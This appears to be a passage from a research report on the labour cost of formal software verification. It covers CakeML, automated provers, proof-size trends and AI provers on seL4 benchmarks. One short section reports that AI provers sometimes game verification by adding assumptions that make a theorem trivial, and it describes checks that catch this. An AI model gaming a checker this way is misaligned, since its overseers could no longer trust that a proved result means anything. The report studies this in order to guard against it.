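CompCert's users have to trust the tools that turn its Rocq code into a runnable program. CakeML is a verified compiler that removes this step from the trusted base. Myreen (2021) recalled in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that the project began as a reaction to how researchers commonly worked. They would write a program as mathematical functions in a proof assistant, prove theorems about the functions and have the proof assistant export them as ordinary code, but no theorem connected the exported code to the functions.

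Around 2012 Magnus Myreen, at Cambridge, and Scott Owens, at Kent, built an exporter that proves this connection every time it runs. Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student, and Michael Norrish then joined them to build CakeML, a compiler that extends the proof to machine code. It compiles a large subset of Standard ML, a functional programming language. The ML family began as a tool for writing proof assistants, and HOL4, the proof assistant that the team used to verify CakeML, is written in ML. In late 2023 Kanabar (2023) still counted only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs, CompCert and CakeML.

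### From source text to machine code

CakeML's main theorem starts with the characters a programmer types and ends with bytes in memory, whereas CompCert's ends at assembly code. The proof covers the parser, type inference, code generation, garbage collection and arithmetic on integers of any size. The first version, which Kumar, Myreen and colleagues presented in *CakeML* in 2014, was an interactive system that read a declaration, compiled it, ran it and printed the result. They proved that on an x86-64 processor one of three things happens:

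- the system stops after printing output that the language definition allows
- it runs forever after printing allowed output
- it stops with an out-of-memory error

Myreen calls the last of these an "irritating get-out clause". A compiler whose programs all ran out of memory immediately would satisfy the theorem. The team couldn't drop the clause, because ML sets no limit on the size of a list or number, but real machines do. In 2020 the project added a way to prove that a particular program stays within a memory limit.

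Leroy had to rework CompCert's language definitions to handle programs that never stop. CakeML's team handled such programs with an imaginary clock. A program starts with some number of ticks, each function call uses one, and the program times out when it has none left. If a source program times out with a given number of ticks, so does the compiled version. A program that runs forever times out however many ticks it starts with, so its compiled version must run forever too. The clock exists only in the proof, so it doesn't slow the compiled code.

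### How the compiler compiles itself

A compiler is also a program, so something has to compile it. For CompCert, that is an unverified OCaml compiler. CakeML's team instead applied CakeML to itself inside HOL4, a process called bootstrapping. Tan (2024), in *Covering the Last Mile in Trustworthy Automated Reasoning with CakeML*, sets it out in four steps, which in simplified notation are:

1. The team writes the compiler as a mathematical function, comp, and proves that comp(S) behaves like S for every source program S.
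2. The exporter translates comp into a CakeML program, P, and proves that running P calculates comp.
3. HOL4 works out comp(P) by logical deduction. This produces a list of bytes, B, and a theorem that comp(P) = B.
4. By step 1, B behaves like P, and by step 2, P calculates comp. So B is machine code that calculates comp.

In step 2, the exporter works from ordinary equations. For example, given fac(0) = 1 and fac(n + 1) = (n + 1) × fac(n), it writes a CakeML factorial function and proves that the function matches the equations. Step 3 is slow because HOL4 has to justify every part of the calculation. Bootstrapping takes about 24 hours on a server with 64 GB of memory.

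Programmers can use the same steps for other programs. The final theorem then relates the program's bytes directly to its specification, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Users of the 2014 version still had to trust the model of the processor, a 30-line C program that starts CakeML, and the prover HOL4, whose core is about 1,000 lines. The project has since connected its Armv8 proofs to an authoritative specification of that architecture. The need to trust HOL4 is harder to remove. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that someone could exploit a bug in a prover to prove that the prover has no bugs. *Metamath Zero* (2019) says that CakeML's version of ML isn't rich enough to run HOL4, so HOL4 still depends on an ordinary ML compiler.

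### What CakeML cost

The project has not published how much labour it took. For several years it had no dedicated funding or named leader, and people contributed out of interest, so there may be no record of their hours. The estimates below are based on names, dates and lines of proof.

Myreen (2019) lists four people for the initial effort of 2012 to 2014. If Kumar worked full-time for two years and the others spent a quarter of their time on it, the first version took 3.5 person-years. If all four worked full-time, it took 8 person-years. CompCert's first complete version took 3 person-years. The CakeML estimates leave out the work on Myreen's earlier tools for proofs about machine code, which the team reused.

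In 2014 Kumar and colleagues predicted that supporting a second type of processor would take much less effort than building the original system. They also expected low-level optimizations to need only modest changes to CakeML's bytecode, a simple internal language just above machine code. Instead, the team abandoned the bytecode and rewrote almost all of the compiler. The new version had eight intermediate languages and soon supported five types of processor, so the first prediction may have been right, but only after the rebuild. Six people wrote the 2016 paper on the new back-end, which suggests that the rebuild took at least as much work as the original.

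By June 2024 CakeML had 698,590 lines of definitions and proofs. CompCert's developers averaged about 17,000 lines per person-year up to 2015, and seL4's about 15,000 up to 2014. At those rates CakeML would have taken about 41 to 47 person-years, or $12 million to $14 million at the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier. The actual effort and cost could easily be higher, because the line count excludes work the team later deleted, including most of the first compiler.

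### Speed compared with other ML compilers

Kumar and colleagues compared the first version with two unverified systems, OCaml's compiler and Poly/ML. The figures show how many times faster each was than OCaml's interpreter, which runs programs without compiling them to machine code:

| Test program | Compiled OCaml | Poly/ML | CakeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | 7.9 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Quicksort | 3.1 | 10.0 | 0.6 |
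| Queue operations | 2.0 | 12.9 | 0.4 |
| Binary tree | 4.3 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

CakeML was slower than the interpreter on three of the four programs and roughly 4 to 7 times slower than compiled OCaml on all of them. The tests were tiny, but the gap with compiled OCaml was far larger than CompCert's gap with GCC.

The rebuilt compiler keeps more values in registers and handles functions with several arguments more efficiently. Myreen describes the benchmarks in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) as showing performance roughly comparable to that of Poly/ML, compiled OCaml and the SML/NJ compiler. Verification therefore didn't prevent CakeML from being fast, but the team had to replace most of a verified compiler to make it so.

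### A verified processor underneath

The model of the processor was one of the largest things CakeML's users had to take on trust. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple 32-bit processor called Silver, proved that its circuit description follows its instruction set, and made it a CakeML target. For a program that counts words, a single theorem now links the program's specification to the circuit's behaviour. They did the same for a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler, all of which already had proofs down to machine code. Unlike the Computational Logic stack of 1989, this stack can run its own compiler.

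Connecting the layers took new thought, but the applications needed almost none. CakeML's theorem had assumed that reading input, writing output and other system calls worked correctly. Lööw and colleagues had to write these calls in Silver machine code and verify them by hand, and found the set-up work "significantly more labour-intensive than expected".

They also found a mistake in CakeML's main theorem. Its assumptions about where pointers could lie in memory were inconsistent, so no machine could meet them all, and the theorem was true but guaranteed nothing. HOL4 accepted the theorem because its proof was valid. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody noticed it until someone tried to prove that a real design met the assumptions.

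Silver is also extremely slow. It doesn't overlap instructions as modern processors do, and it ran on a reprogrammable chip. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours on Silver and two to three seconds on an Intel processor. CakeML's *Projects*, an undated overview, lists the hardware work as idle.

### Candle, a verified proof assistant

Myreen and Owens wanted a verified proof assistant from early on. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, proved that the rules of higher-order logic, the logic HOL4 uses, never lead from true statements to false ones. Kumar then used CakeML to produce a verified implementation of those rules mostly automatically. This work led the team to publish Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, in 2022.

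People use HOL Light interactively, writing new code and running it in the same session, so Candle has to compile code while it is running. The first version of CakeML could do this, and Myreen thinks it was perhaps the hardest part of that version to verify. The rebuilt compiler could only compile complete programs in advance, so the team had to implement and verify the feature again. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) describes restoring it as "an extensive project" that involved changing both the compiler and its proofs.

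### Pancake and other languages

Device drivers need direct control over memory, which ML doesn't give them, so the team designed a small systems language called Pancake. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) explains that Pancake programs pass through two new intermediate languages and then enter CakeML's compiler partway through. From there, CakeML's existing phases choose instructions, assign registers, lay out the stack and write the machine code. The team could therefore reuse many of CakeML's proofs and its support for six types of processor.

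Other languages can be compiled into CakeML source code. PureCake does this for a language similar to Haskell, and Lasnier, Yallop and Myreen did it for Scheme in work published in 2026. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan built a compiler for Dafny, the language used in the absolute value example. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) gives proofs for both the compiler and the step that generates Dafny's logical claims, so users don't have to take either on trust.

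### Checkers for unverified solvers

CakeML's developers consider proof checkers an excellent use for the compiler. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. If it finds some, they are easy to check. If it reports that none exist, the reason could be a bug, so modern solvers also write out a proof. Take these four conditions:

p or q
p or not q
not p or q
not p or not q

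If p is false, the first condition requires q to be true and the second requires q to be false, so p must be true. The last two conditions then contradict each other in the same way, so no values satisfy all the conditions. The solver only has to record "p" and then "contradiction", and a checker can confirm both steps by filling in the values that each condition forces.

CakeML's checker for such proofs, cake_lpr, has a theorem about its machine code: if it prints that a problem is verified unsatisfiable, then no values satisfy the conditions in the input file. Recent SAT competitions have used the checker. As with CompCert's register allocation, only the checker needs a correctness proof.

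The project has since built checkers for other kinds of problem. One shared checker works with several front ends for graph problems, such as whether one graph contains another. A 2026 paper covers graph colouring. Tan found that some optimizations helped all the checkers but many had to be specific to one kind of problem, so reuse is still limited.

### Whether the additions became cheaper

No one has built the same additions without CakeML, so we have to infer any saving in effort. The clearest figure is five months, the length of the internship in which Armaël Guéneau built a system for proving properties of CakeML programs and proved it sound for the whole language. Guéneau had already worked with a similar system for OCaml, and he could build on CakeML's existing precise definition. The Dafny and Scheme papers have three authors each, which suggests perhaps one or two person-years per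 compiler. A team starting from nothing would also have needed a back-end, and CakeML's probably took at least 3.5 person-years.

How much earlier work an addition can reuse seems to depend on where it joins the system. Pancake and the Dafny compiler feed programs into a finished compiler, so most of its proofs can stay unchanged. Adding run-time compilation affected the whole compiler, so the team had to revisit proofs throughout, much as seL4's developers did when a change disturbed many invariants. Silver fell in between, because CakeML was ready for another processor but the team had never had to prove the compiler's assumptions about system calls.

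Old results also need upkeep. A student project let users watch a program pass through each stage of the compiler, but the current compiler no longer supports all of that project's features. Work on memory limits and floating-point numbers is idle, according to CakeML's overview.

Much of what accumulated may also be expertise. Myreen is an author of 49 of the 58 papers that CakeML lists from 2012 to 2026. Outsiders have built on CakeML too, but with more difficulty. Lars Hupel and Tobias Nipkow wrote an exporter from Isabelle to CakeML, and needed another tool to carry CakeML's language definition from one proof assistant to the other. *Misquoted No More* (2026) notes that the proofs for the translations from Isabelle and Dafny concern mathematical models of those languages, and that no proof connects the models to the languages people actually use.

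CompCert is better evidence that independent teams can share a verified base. Other researchers built on it to create Vélus, a verified compiler for a language used in control systems. The Verified Software Toolchain combines CompCert with tools for proving C programs correct, and researchers have used it to verify OpenSSL's code for SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function.

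## Automated provers and the cost trend before AI, 2014 to 2024

People wrote the proofs of CompCert, seL4 and CakeML largely by hand in proof assistants. In the 2010s several teams tried to verify operating systems, network services and cryptography with less labour. Some used automated provers, and others designed programming languages that made the proofs easier. If these tools steadily reduced the labour of verification, their record is the natural starting point for forecasting how much labour guaranteed-safe AI would take without AI-written proofs.

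### How an automated prover handles a loop

The absolute value function has only two paths, so a prover can check each of them. A loop can repeat any number of times, and the prover can't check every possible length separately. Take a loop that finds the largest number in a list a with n entries, where n is at least 1:

```
m = a[0]
i = 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m: m = a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification requires the final m to be at least as large as every entry. (A full specification would also require m to be in the list, or the program could return any huge number.) The programmer adds a loop invariant:

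i ≤ n, and m ≥ a[j] for every j < i

The prover now has three claims to prove:

- The invariant holds before the loop starts.
- If the invariant holds before a pass through the loop, it holds after that pass.
- If the invariant holds when the loop stops, the specification holds too.

At the start, i is 1 and m equals a[0], the only entry seen so far. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant covers the whole list. To prove that each pass preserves the invariant, the SMT solver looks for a counterexample, a case where the invariant holds before the pass but some entry up to a[i] is larger than m afterwards. None exists, because the pass makes m at least as large as a[i], and m was already at least as large as every earlier entry and never decreases. The proof therefore covers lists of every length, and the programmer wrote one extra line to get it.

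Most of the difficulty in verifying bigger programs comes from the words "for every j". They stand for an unlimited number of facts, and the solver has to choose which ones to try. In a large system, each fact can lead to several more, and the solver may run out of time on a true claim.

### Ironclad and IronFleet

Researchers at Microsoft used Dafny for two ambitious early projects. Ironclad (2014) was a set of security-sensitive services that they verified down to assembly code. IronFleet (2015) consisted of two systems that each run on several computers. IronRSL keeps copies of a service on different machines so that the service survives if one machine fails, and IronKV stores data across machines. The team proved that both systems give only correct answers and that, under certain assumptions about the network, they eventually answer.

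IronFleet took 3.7 person-years for 5,114 lines of code, or about 0.7 person-years per thousand lines. This effort included developing the method, so the fair comparison is with the seL4 figure that includes tools, 2.6 person-years per thousand lines. IronFleet's central specifications were short, at 85 lines for IronRSL and 34 for IronKV, but supporting definitions brought the total to about 1,400 lines.

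Developers usually got an answer from the prover within ten seconds of changing a piece of code. Checking everything took about six hours on one machine, but six to eight minutes when spread across a cloud service. Slides by Klein and colleagues quote an seL4 engineer who estimated they had spent weeks, over the years, waiting for Isabelle.

In return, the IronFleet team had to manage the solver by hiding definitions it didn't need and modifying Dafny so that a programmer could limit how many times the solver expanded a recursive definition. They also had to build basic libraries. Their first library for turning IronRSL's messages into bytes took a person-month, and hardly any of it would have been useful elsewhere. They then spent several more weeks on a general version, after which the part specific to IronRSL took two hours.

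Apart from unverified pieces such as the client program, IronRSL and IronKV worked the first time the team ran them. An unverified competitor could handle up to 2.4 times as many requests per second as IronRSL, while IronKV's performance was competitive with that of Redis, a popular data store. Programs run faster when they change data in place, but such changes are harder to verify, and every optimization needs its own proof. The verified systems also lacked some standard features, such as recovery after a crash.

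### CertiKOS and SeKVM

seL4's proofs still cover only one processor core. *CertiKOS* (2016) describes a kernel of 6,500 lines that runs on several cores at once, with a proof of functional correctness in Rocq. Its developers divided the kernel into layers and verified each one using only the specification of the layer below. Code that uses a lock, for example, can treat taking the lock as a single step and ignore the instructions that implement it. Much of the code above the locks can then be verified almost as if it ran alone. The team compiled the kernel's C code with an extended version of CompCert, so this project also benefited from Leroy's original investment.

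SeKVM (2021) was built from KVM, a hypervisor already in use that lets Linux run virtual machines. Its developers moved the parts that protect each virtual machine's data into a core of 3,800 lines and verified that core in Rocq. The theorem guarantees that the data stay confidential and intact even if the rest of KVM misbehaves. This is much weaker than proving that the whole hypervisor works correctly, but it may be the guarantee that cloud customers care about most.

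Both projects used a proof assistant, so any savings came mainly from the system's design and the choice of property to prove, rather than from automated provers.

### Languages that do part of the proof

Heiser's group took another approach with Cogent, the language whose compiler produces a proof along with C code. Cogent requires a program to use each piece of changeable data exactly once. Nothing else can then refer to the old version, so the compiled code can safely overwrite it. The proof can treat an update as calculating a new value from the old one, which is far easier to reason about than pointers.

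In a 2016 post on microkerneldude, Heiser reported 0.6 person-years of verification per thousand lines for BilbyFs, a file system written in Cogent, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The group had verified only two of its operations, though:

| Operation | Lines of Cogent | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| sync(), which writes pending changes to storage | 300 | 5,700 |
| iget(), which looks up a file's details | 200 | 1,800 |

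At the reported rate, the two together took about 0.3 person-years. A file system is also easier to divide into independent parts than a microkernel, so Cogent can't account for the whole difference. Cogent's restrictions on data make its programs depend on a library of C data structures, which people have to verify by hand. If the group had rewritten seL4 in Cogent, much of the kernel would have ended up in that library.

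The doubled processor load came partly from needless data copying, which Heiser expected a better compiler to fix. The extra load might never slow a computer whose disk is the bottleneck, but it would slow a busy server.

HACL*, a cryptographic library published in 2017, shows how well this approach can work on a suitable problem. Its developers wrote it in F*, a language with an SMT-based prover, and compiled it to C. They proved that each function gives the results its published standard requires and uses memory safely. They also gave secret values a type that allows operations such as addition and multiplication but not branching, which prevents a common way of leaking keys through timing. The C code ran as fast as the best C code in two leading libraries, although hand-optimized assembly was up to 5.7 times faster. Mozilla adopted parts of the library for Firefox.

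Cryptography has the same advantages as the floating-point circuits that Intel verified. The specifications are short, somebody else has already written them, and they rarely change.

More recently, teams have written operating system code in Rust and verified it with Verus, an automated prover for that language. Rust restricts how programs share memory, much as Cogent does. Its ordinary compiler enforces these rules, so the solver can skip many checks of whether two pointers lead to the same data. Rust also has a large community and a mature compiler, which Cogent never had.

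### The series so far

The table combines these projects with the ones from earlier sections. Code, specification and proof are in thousands of lines.

| Year | System | Property proved | Code | Spec. | Proof | Person-years | Cost ratio | Speed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Intel Core i7 execution cluster | correct results of microinstructions | about 300 | – | – | 20 | about 1, against testing | – |
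| 2009 | CompCert | compiled code behaves as the source allows | 6.9 | 4.2 | 32 | 3 | 2–6 | 12% |
| 2009 | seL4 | functional correctness | 8.7 | 4.9 | 165 | 13.7–22.7 | 2–10 | about 10% |
| 2014 | CakeML, first version | correct from source text to machine code | – | – | – | 3.5–8 (estimate) | – | 4–7 times slower |
| 2014 | Ironclad | security of services, down to assembly | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | – | – | – |
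| 2015 | IronFleet | correct answers, and eventual answers | 5.1 | 1.4 | 39 | 3.7 | about 3 | up to 2.4 times slower |
| 2016 | CertiKOS | functional correctness on several cores | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | BilbyFs in Cogent, two operations | functional correctness | 0.5 | – | 7.5 | 0.3 | – | double processor load |
| 2017 | HACL* | correct results, memory safety, no secret-dependent branches | – | – | – | – | – | none against C |
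| 2021 | SeKVM | confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | – | – | – |
| by 2025 | Smaller Verus system | – | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| by 2025 | Larger Verus system | – | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | – | – | – |

IronFleet's cost ratio is an estimate from COCOMO, the formula used earlier for CompCert. COCOMO predicts about 13 person-months for 5,100 lines of ordinary code, and IronFleet took 3.7 person-years, or 3.3 times as long. The line counts for Ironclad, CertiKOS, SeKVM and the Verus systems come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), another of Heiser's posts on microkerneldude. Heiser didn't name the Verus systems because he wanted to avoid shaming the researchers whose paper he was criticising.

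### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

That paper compared systems by their lines of proof per line of code, a ratio Heiser calls "a meaningless metric". The ratio was 20 for seL4 and 5 for Ironclad, which makes it look as if automated provers had cut the effort of verification by three-quarters. Heiser uses a function that sorts a list of integers to show why the ratio is meaningless.

A specification for a sorting function might require only that the output be a list of the right length in increasing order. A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If the specification also required every number in the output to appear in the input, a function could still pass after turning [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. To rule this out, the specification must require each number to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

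Each stronger specification needs a longer proof, but the sorting code stays the same, so a team can lower its ratio of proof to code just by proving less. The ratio also depends on the algorithm, since a simple sorting method and a fast, complicated one can meet the same specification with very different amounts of code.

In IronFleet, the ratio of proof to code depends on which proofs are counted. For the same 5,114 lines of code, the ratio is 7.7 with all the proofs, 5.7 without the proofs that the systems eventually answer requests, and 3.6 with only the proofs that connect the code to the design of the protocols.

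Cogent's ratio of proof to code understates the drop in effort. The two verified operations needed 15 lines of proof per line of code, only a quarter fewer than seL4, but the reported effort per line fell by more than half.

Published figures often combine numbers that don't belong together. *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang, 2017) lists seL4 as 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years. The 11 person-years cover the original correctness proof, which had about 165,000 handwritten lines, while the 480,000 lines include years of later work on security and other properties. Dividing 480,000 by 11 gives about 44,000 lines of proof per person-year, about three times the real rate. The ratio for the larger Verus system fell from 7.5 in the original paper to about 2.4 in Heiser's updated figures.

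Heiser recommends comparing proof size with specification size instead of code size. This is better, but the strongest specification can be shorter than a weaker one and still be harder to prove. In the sorting example, the rule that every number must appear equally often in the input and output makes the weaker rules redundant, because it already ensures that the lists have the same length and contain the same numbers.

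### Proof size and the square of the specification

The best evidence about how proofs grow comes from *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015). The study covers 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results from which engineers build a large proof, taken from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. Together they contain about 215,000 lines of proof.

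For each lemma, they counted the distinct definitions needed to state it, including the definitions on which those definitions depend. They compared this with the number of lines needed to prove it, including the proofs of any supporting lemmas. Proof size rose roughly with the square of statement size:

proof size ≈ c × (statement size)²

The relationship was much weaker before the researchers left out definitions that a lemma's proof never used. Engineers often state a lemma about one particular object when the same proof would work for any object of that kind. Such a lemma can mention thousands of definitions and have a proof two lines long. Across the six collections of proofs they studied, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 before the adjustment and from 0.73 to 0.94 after it.

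The adjustment is reasonable for explaining past proofs, but it uses information that only a finished proof provides. Klein and colleagues argue that an experienced engineer could make a similar adjustment in advance by ignoring obviously irrelevant definitions. They also report that c varied widely between projects, so a team can use the square law to guess how its own work will grow, but can't use another project's figures to predict how much work a proof will take.

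No such formula will work for every program. A short program could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and sound an alarm if it finds any. Proving that the alarm never sounds would require proving the theorem.

Klein and colleagues also looked for a way to estimate costs before anyone writes a formal specification. They scored each seL4 operation on a standard measure of functionality, working from the kernel's user manual, but the scores poorly predicted the size of either the code or the specification. A developer of guaranteed-safe AI who has only an informal description of safety would therefore have little basis for a cost estimate.

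If the square law is right, we can compare systems by dividing the size of the proof by the square of the size of the specification, both in thousands of lines:

| System | Type of prover | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | proof assistant | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| seL4 | proof assistant | 19 | 6.9 |
| SeKVM | proof assistant | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| CertiKOS | proof assistant | 15 | 48 |
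| Ironclad | automated prover | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| IronFleet | automated prover | 7.7 | 20 |
| Smaller Verus system | automated prover | 10 | 14 |
| Larger Verus system | automated prover | 2.4 | 2.1 |

seL4 has the worst ratio of proof to code, but it looks fairly good once we allow for its large specification. Heiser compared seL4 and SeKVM with Ironclad and the larger Verus system, and read an improvement of about five times off a graph, while warning that the lines on it were not reliable predictors. The figures in the table give a smaller improvement, between 2.6 and 4 times. Adding the other systems makes even that doubtful, because the two types of prover overlap almost completely. CompCert, which Leroy verified with a proof assistant in 2009, has the lowest figure of all.

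These comparisons are rough. A line of Isabelle doesn't correspond to a line of Dafny, and CompCert's specification looks large because it includes the definitions of its intermediate languages. Matichuk and colleagues counted definitions instead of lines, and nobody has shown that the square law holds for automated provers. Heiser suggests that very small systems may look bad because every project has fixed overhead, which could explain the smaller Verus system's result.

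### Splitting a system into modules

Under the square law, splitting a specification of size S into k equal, independent modules cuts the work to S²/k, but Heiser warns that this is oversimplified. Modules are rarely equal, their specifications add up to more than the original, and someone has to prove that the modules work together.

We can include some of this by giving each module an extra specification of size i for its interface with the others. The work is then

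k × (S/k + i)² = S²/k + 2Si + ki²

Take S = 100 and i = 5:

| Modules | Work with no interfaces | Work with interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 (no interface needed) |
| 5 | 2,000 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| 20 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 2,450 |
| 100 | 100 | 3,600 |

The work is smallest at k = S/i, or 20 modules here, where it equals 4Si. That is a fivefold saving, compared with the twentyfold saving predicted by the simple formula, and splitting the system further increases the work. But if interfaces stay the same size, doubling the system only doubles the work, so good modular design matters more as systems grow.

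The saving depends on how much of the specification can be split. If half of it can't be, that half needs 50² = 2,500 units of work, a quarter of the original total, however the team divides the rest. seL4 is an extreme case because its functions depend heavily on one another. In Heiser's experience, systems that claim to be like seL4 but simpler or more modular always give up some generality or speed.

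### What remains of the trend

Labour is the most direct measure of cost, but only a few of these projects have usable figures. In person-years per thousand lines, CompCert took 0.4, seL4 took 2.6 including its tools, and IronFleet took 0.7. Labour per line fell by a factor of 3.6 between seL4 in 2009 and IronFleet in 2015, halving about every three years, but it rose by two-thirds if we start from CompCert, also in 2009. Cogent took 0.6, but that figure covers only 500 lines, and by the square law a complete file system would probably have taken more labour per line.

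The teams also chose code they expected to be able to verify. HACL* had short published specifications, and SeKVM's developers left most of the hypervisor out of the proof. A team that gives up on a proof after two years may never publish anything, so the record probably understates the effort needed to verify a typical program.

Even so, automated provers seem to have modestly reduced the work for systems whose specifications suit an SMT solver, by a factor of perhaps three or four compared with seL4. A fourfold reduction over the 15 years from 2009 to 2024 would average about 9% a year. The speed of verified code improved more clearly in the right circumstances, since HACL* matched good C code while the first version of CakeML was several times slower than its competitors.

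As in the chip industry, some of the progress went into harder problems rather than lower costs. CertiKOS handled several cores and IronFleet handled several machines, both of which the original seL4 proof avoided. Maintenance also continued throughout. Klein and colleagues' slides sum up the seL4 team's experience as "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever."

### Heiser's forecast

In the 2016 post, Heiser aimed to make verified software as cheap as ordinary software with no assurance. He put the remaining cost gap at a factor of two to three, estimated that Cogent had at least halved it, and was "confident we'll get there in a few years".

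The tools of the time did not achieve this. In April 2025, nine years later, Heiser wrote that he didn't expect to see anything comparable to seL4 verified at significantly lower cost soon. He gave an automated prover "a snowball's chance in hell" of handling a system that complex in the near future. The proofs for LionsOS, the system built on seL4, were still unfinished in 2026.

Klein's slides from April 2016 included real-time features and the elimination of timing leaks in the roadmap for seL4. The real-time proof took another ten years, and the proof about timing leaks was still unfinished in mid-2026. Cheaper verification would have let the project prove more with its limited funding.

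Verified software reached ordinary cost in a few places, but not by the route Heiser predicted. Intel and Airbus achieved it by replacing expensive tests with proofs. Most software developers had no such tests to replace, so they still needed proofs to become much cheaper. Heiser's 2025 assessment covered proofs written by people and proofs found by SMT solvers, but not proofs written by AI.

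## AI provers on benchmarks and small projects, 2024 to mid-2026

Researchers first measured how well language models write proofs by hiding existing proofs and asking a model to prove the same theorems. seL4 was an obvious test case because its proofs are public and its developers recorded how much work the proofs took.

### How a model and a checker work together

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a small seL4 theorem about swapping two capabilities. The theorem is that if every object in the kernel is valid before the swap, and each capability is allowed in its new place, then every object is still valid afterwards. The human-written proof first replaces "swap" with its definition, a sequence of smaller operations. It then works backwards through those operations, using facts already proved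 about each one, until only simple claims remain for Isabelle to prove.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove this theorem, and Isabelle rejected both attempts. One left seven goals unproved, and the other cited a lemma that doesn't exist.

He and colleagues' system, known as Stepwise, builds a proof one step at a time:

1. A language model reads the current goals and suggests 128 possible next steps.
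2. Isabelle tries each step. If a step fails, simple rules try to repair it, for example by replacing an invented lemma name with the closest real one.
3. Other tools throw out duplicates and any new goal that has a counterexample, since no proof of it can exist.
4. The program ranks the remaining goals by how likely the model thought the steps leading to them were, averaged over the length of the proof so far. It then repeats the process from the most promising ones.
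5. If the search runs out of attempts, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls outside automated provers, tries to finish the 16 best partial proofs.

As with the AI's guesses about processor invariants, a wrong step only wastes computing time. The model can still try to cheat, for instance by adding an assumption that makes the theorem trivial. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) rejected 14% of their best agent's unsolved specifications for cheating. Eureka, a public service that writes Lean proofs, guards against cheating with a separate program that confirms the theorem is unchanged, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and checks the whole proof again (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Eureka*).

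A wrong specification is harder to catch. If it requires too much, no proof exists, and the failure may expose the mistake. Eureka found one such case in the VERINA benchmark, where it proved that a theorem missing a necessary condition was false. If a specification requires too little, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of their specifications for *A benchmark for vericoding* and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy.

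In a less clear-cut case from *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), two AI models wrote the textbook version of an algorithm for flows through a network, and it passed every test. The proof failed because the specification and the textbook treated duplicate connections differently. The system found a network on which the code did not meet the specification and sent the code back for repair, and one of the models produced a version it could prove correct. That proof shows that the code matches the specification, but a user might have wanted the textbook's treatment of duplicates.

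### Three attempts at seL4's proofs

*Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) was the first benchmark built from seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) presented a system called AutoReal, and He and colleagues presented Stepwise in July.

| System | Language model | Theorems tested | Attempts per theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340, with proofs of up to 20 lines | 5 | 27% |
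| AutoReal | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 proofs | 660, from ten parts of the project | up to 256 | 52% |
| Stepwise | 7 billion parameters, trained on seL4 proofs | about 2,860 | step-by-step search | 76–78% |

The Stepwise paper reports that its system proved 77.6% of theorems, but its counts of 2,167 proved and 692 unproved give about 76%. Models with 7 billion parameters are small enough for a company to run on its own machines, which matters to developers who can't send confidential code to an outside service.

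The percentages can't be compared directly, because each team chose different theorems. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own set, it proved only 5.6%. Sledgehammer alone, with no language model, proved 40%. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed per theorem. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to about 21% with one attempt, and AutoReal's from 52% to 37% with five.

Much of Stepwise's success came from the tools around the model. On a sample of 200 theorems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek proved 5.5% unaided and 12.5% with step-by-step search. Giving it similar proof steps and relevant lemmas raised this to 33%, and adding Sledgehammer raised it to 52%. The small trained model, with search and Sledgehammer, proved 70%.

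The provers in Selene and Stepwise both did much better on short proofs. In Selene, GPT-4 with five attempts proved 52% of the theorems with one-line human proofs, but only one of the 59 with human proofs of seven to 20 lines. Stepwise still proved only about 20% of the theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines.

The Stepwise paper estimates that the system would reduce proof-writing effort by about 80%. But this calculation gives a one-line proof the same weight as a 50-line one. The theorems that Stepwise proved by itself account for 36% of the human-written lines in the test set. If effort is proportional to proof length, as the seL4 records suggest, Stepwise would have saved about 4 of the 11 person-years spent on seL4's original correctness proof. That would reduce the cost ratio, excluding tools, from 6.2 to about 4.4.

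The computing cost is small by comparison. He and colleagues put the cost of the search at about $4.10 per theorem with a commercial model. At that price, running it on all 29,125 theorems in their seL4 dataset would cost about $120,000, compared with $3.3 million for the 11 person-years at the $300,000 rate assumed earlier.

Even an estimate of 4 person-years saved is probably too high, because proving an existing lemma is easier than inventing it. Each theorem in these tests came from a finished project, so somebody had already worked out that it was true and useful in that form. The supporting lemmas were also in place. AutoReal also received a list of the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. In a test on 105 theorems, it proved 57 with that list and 24 without it.

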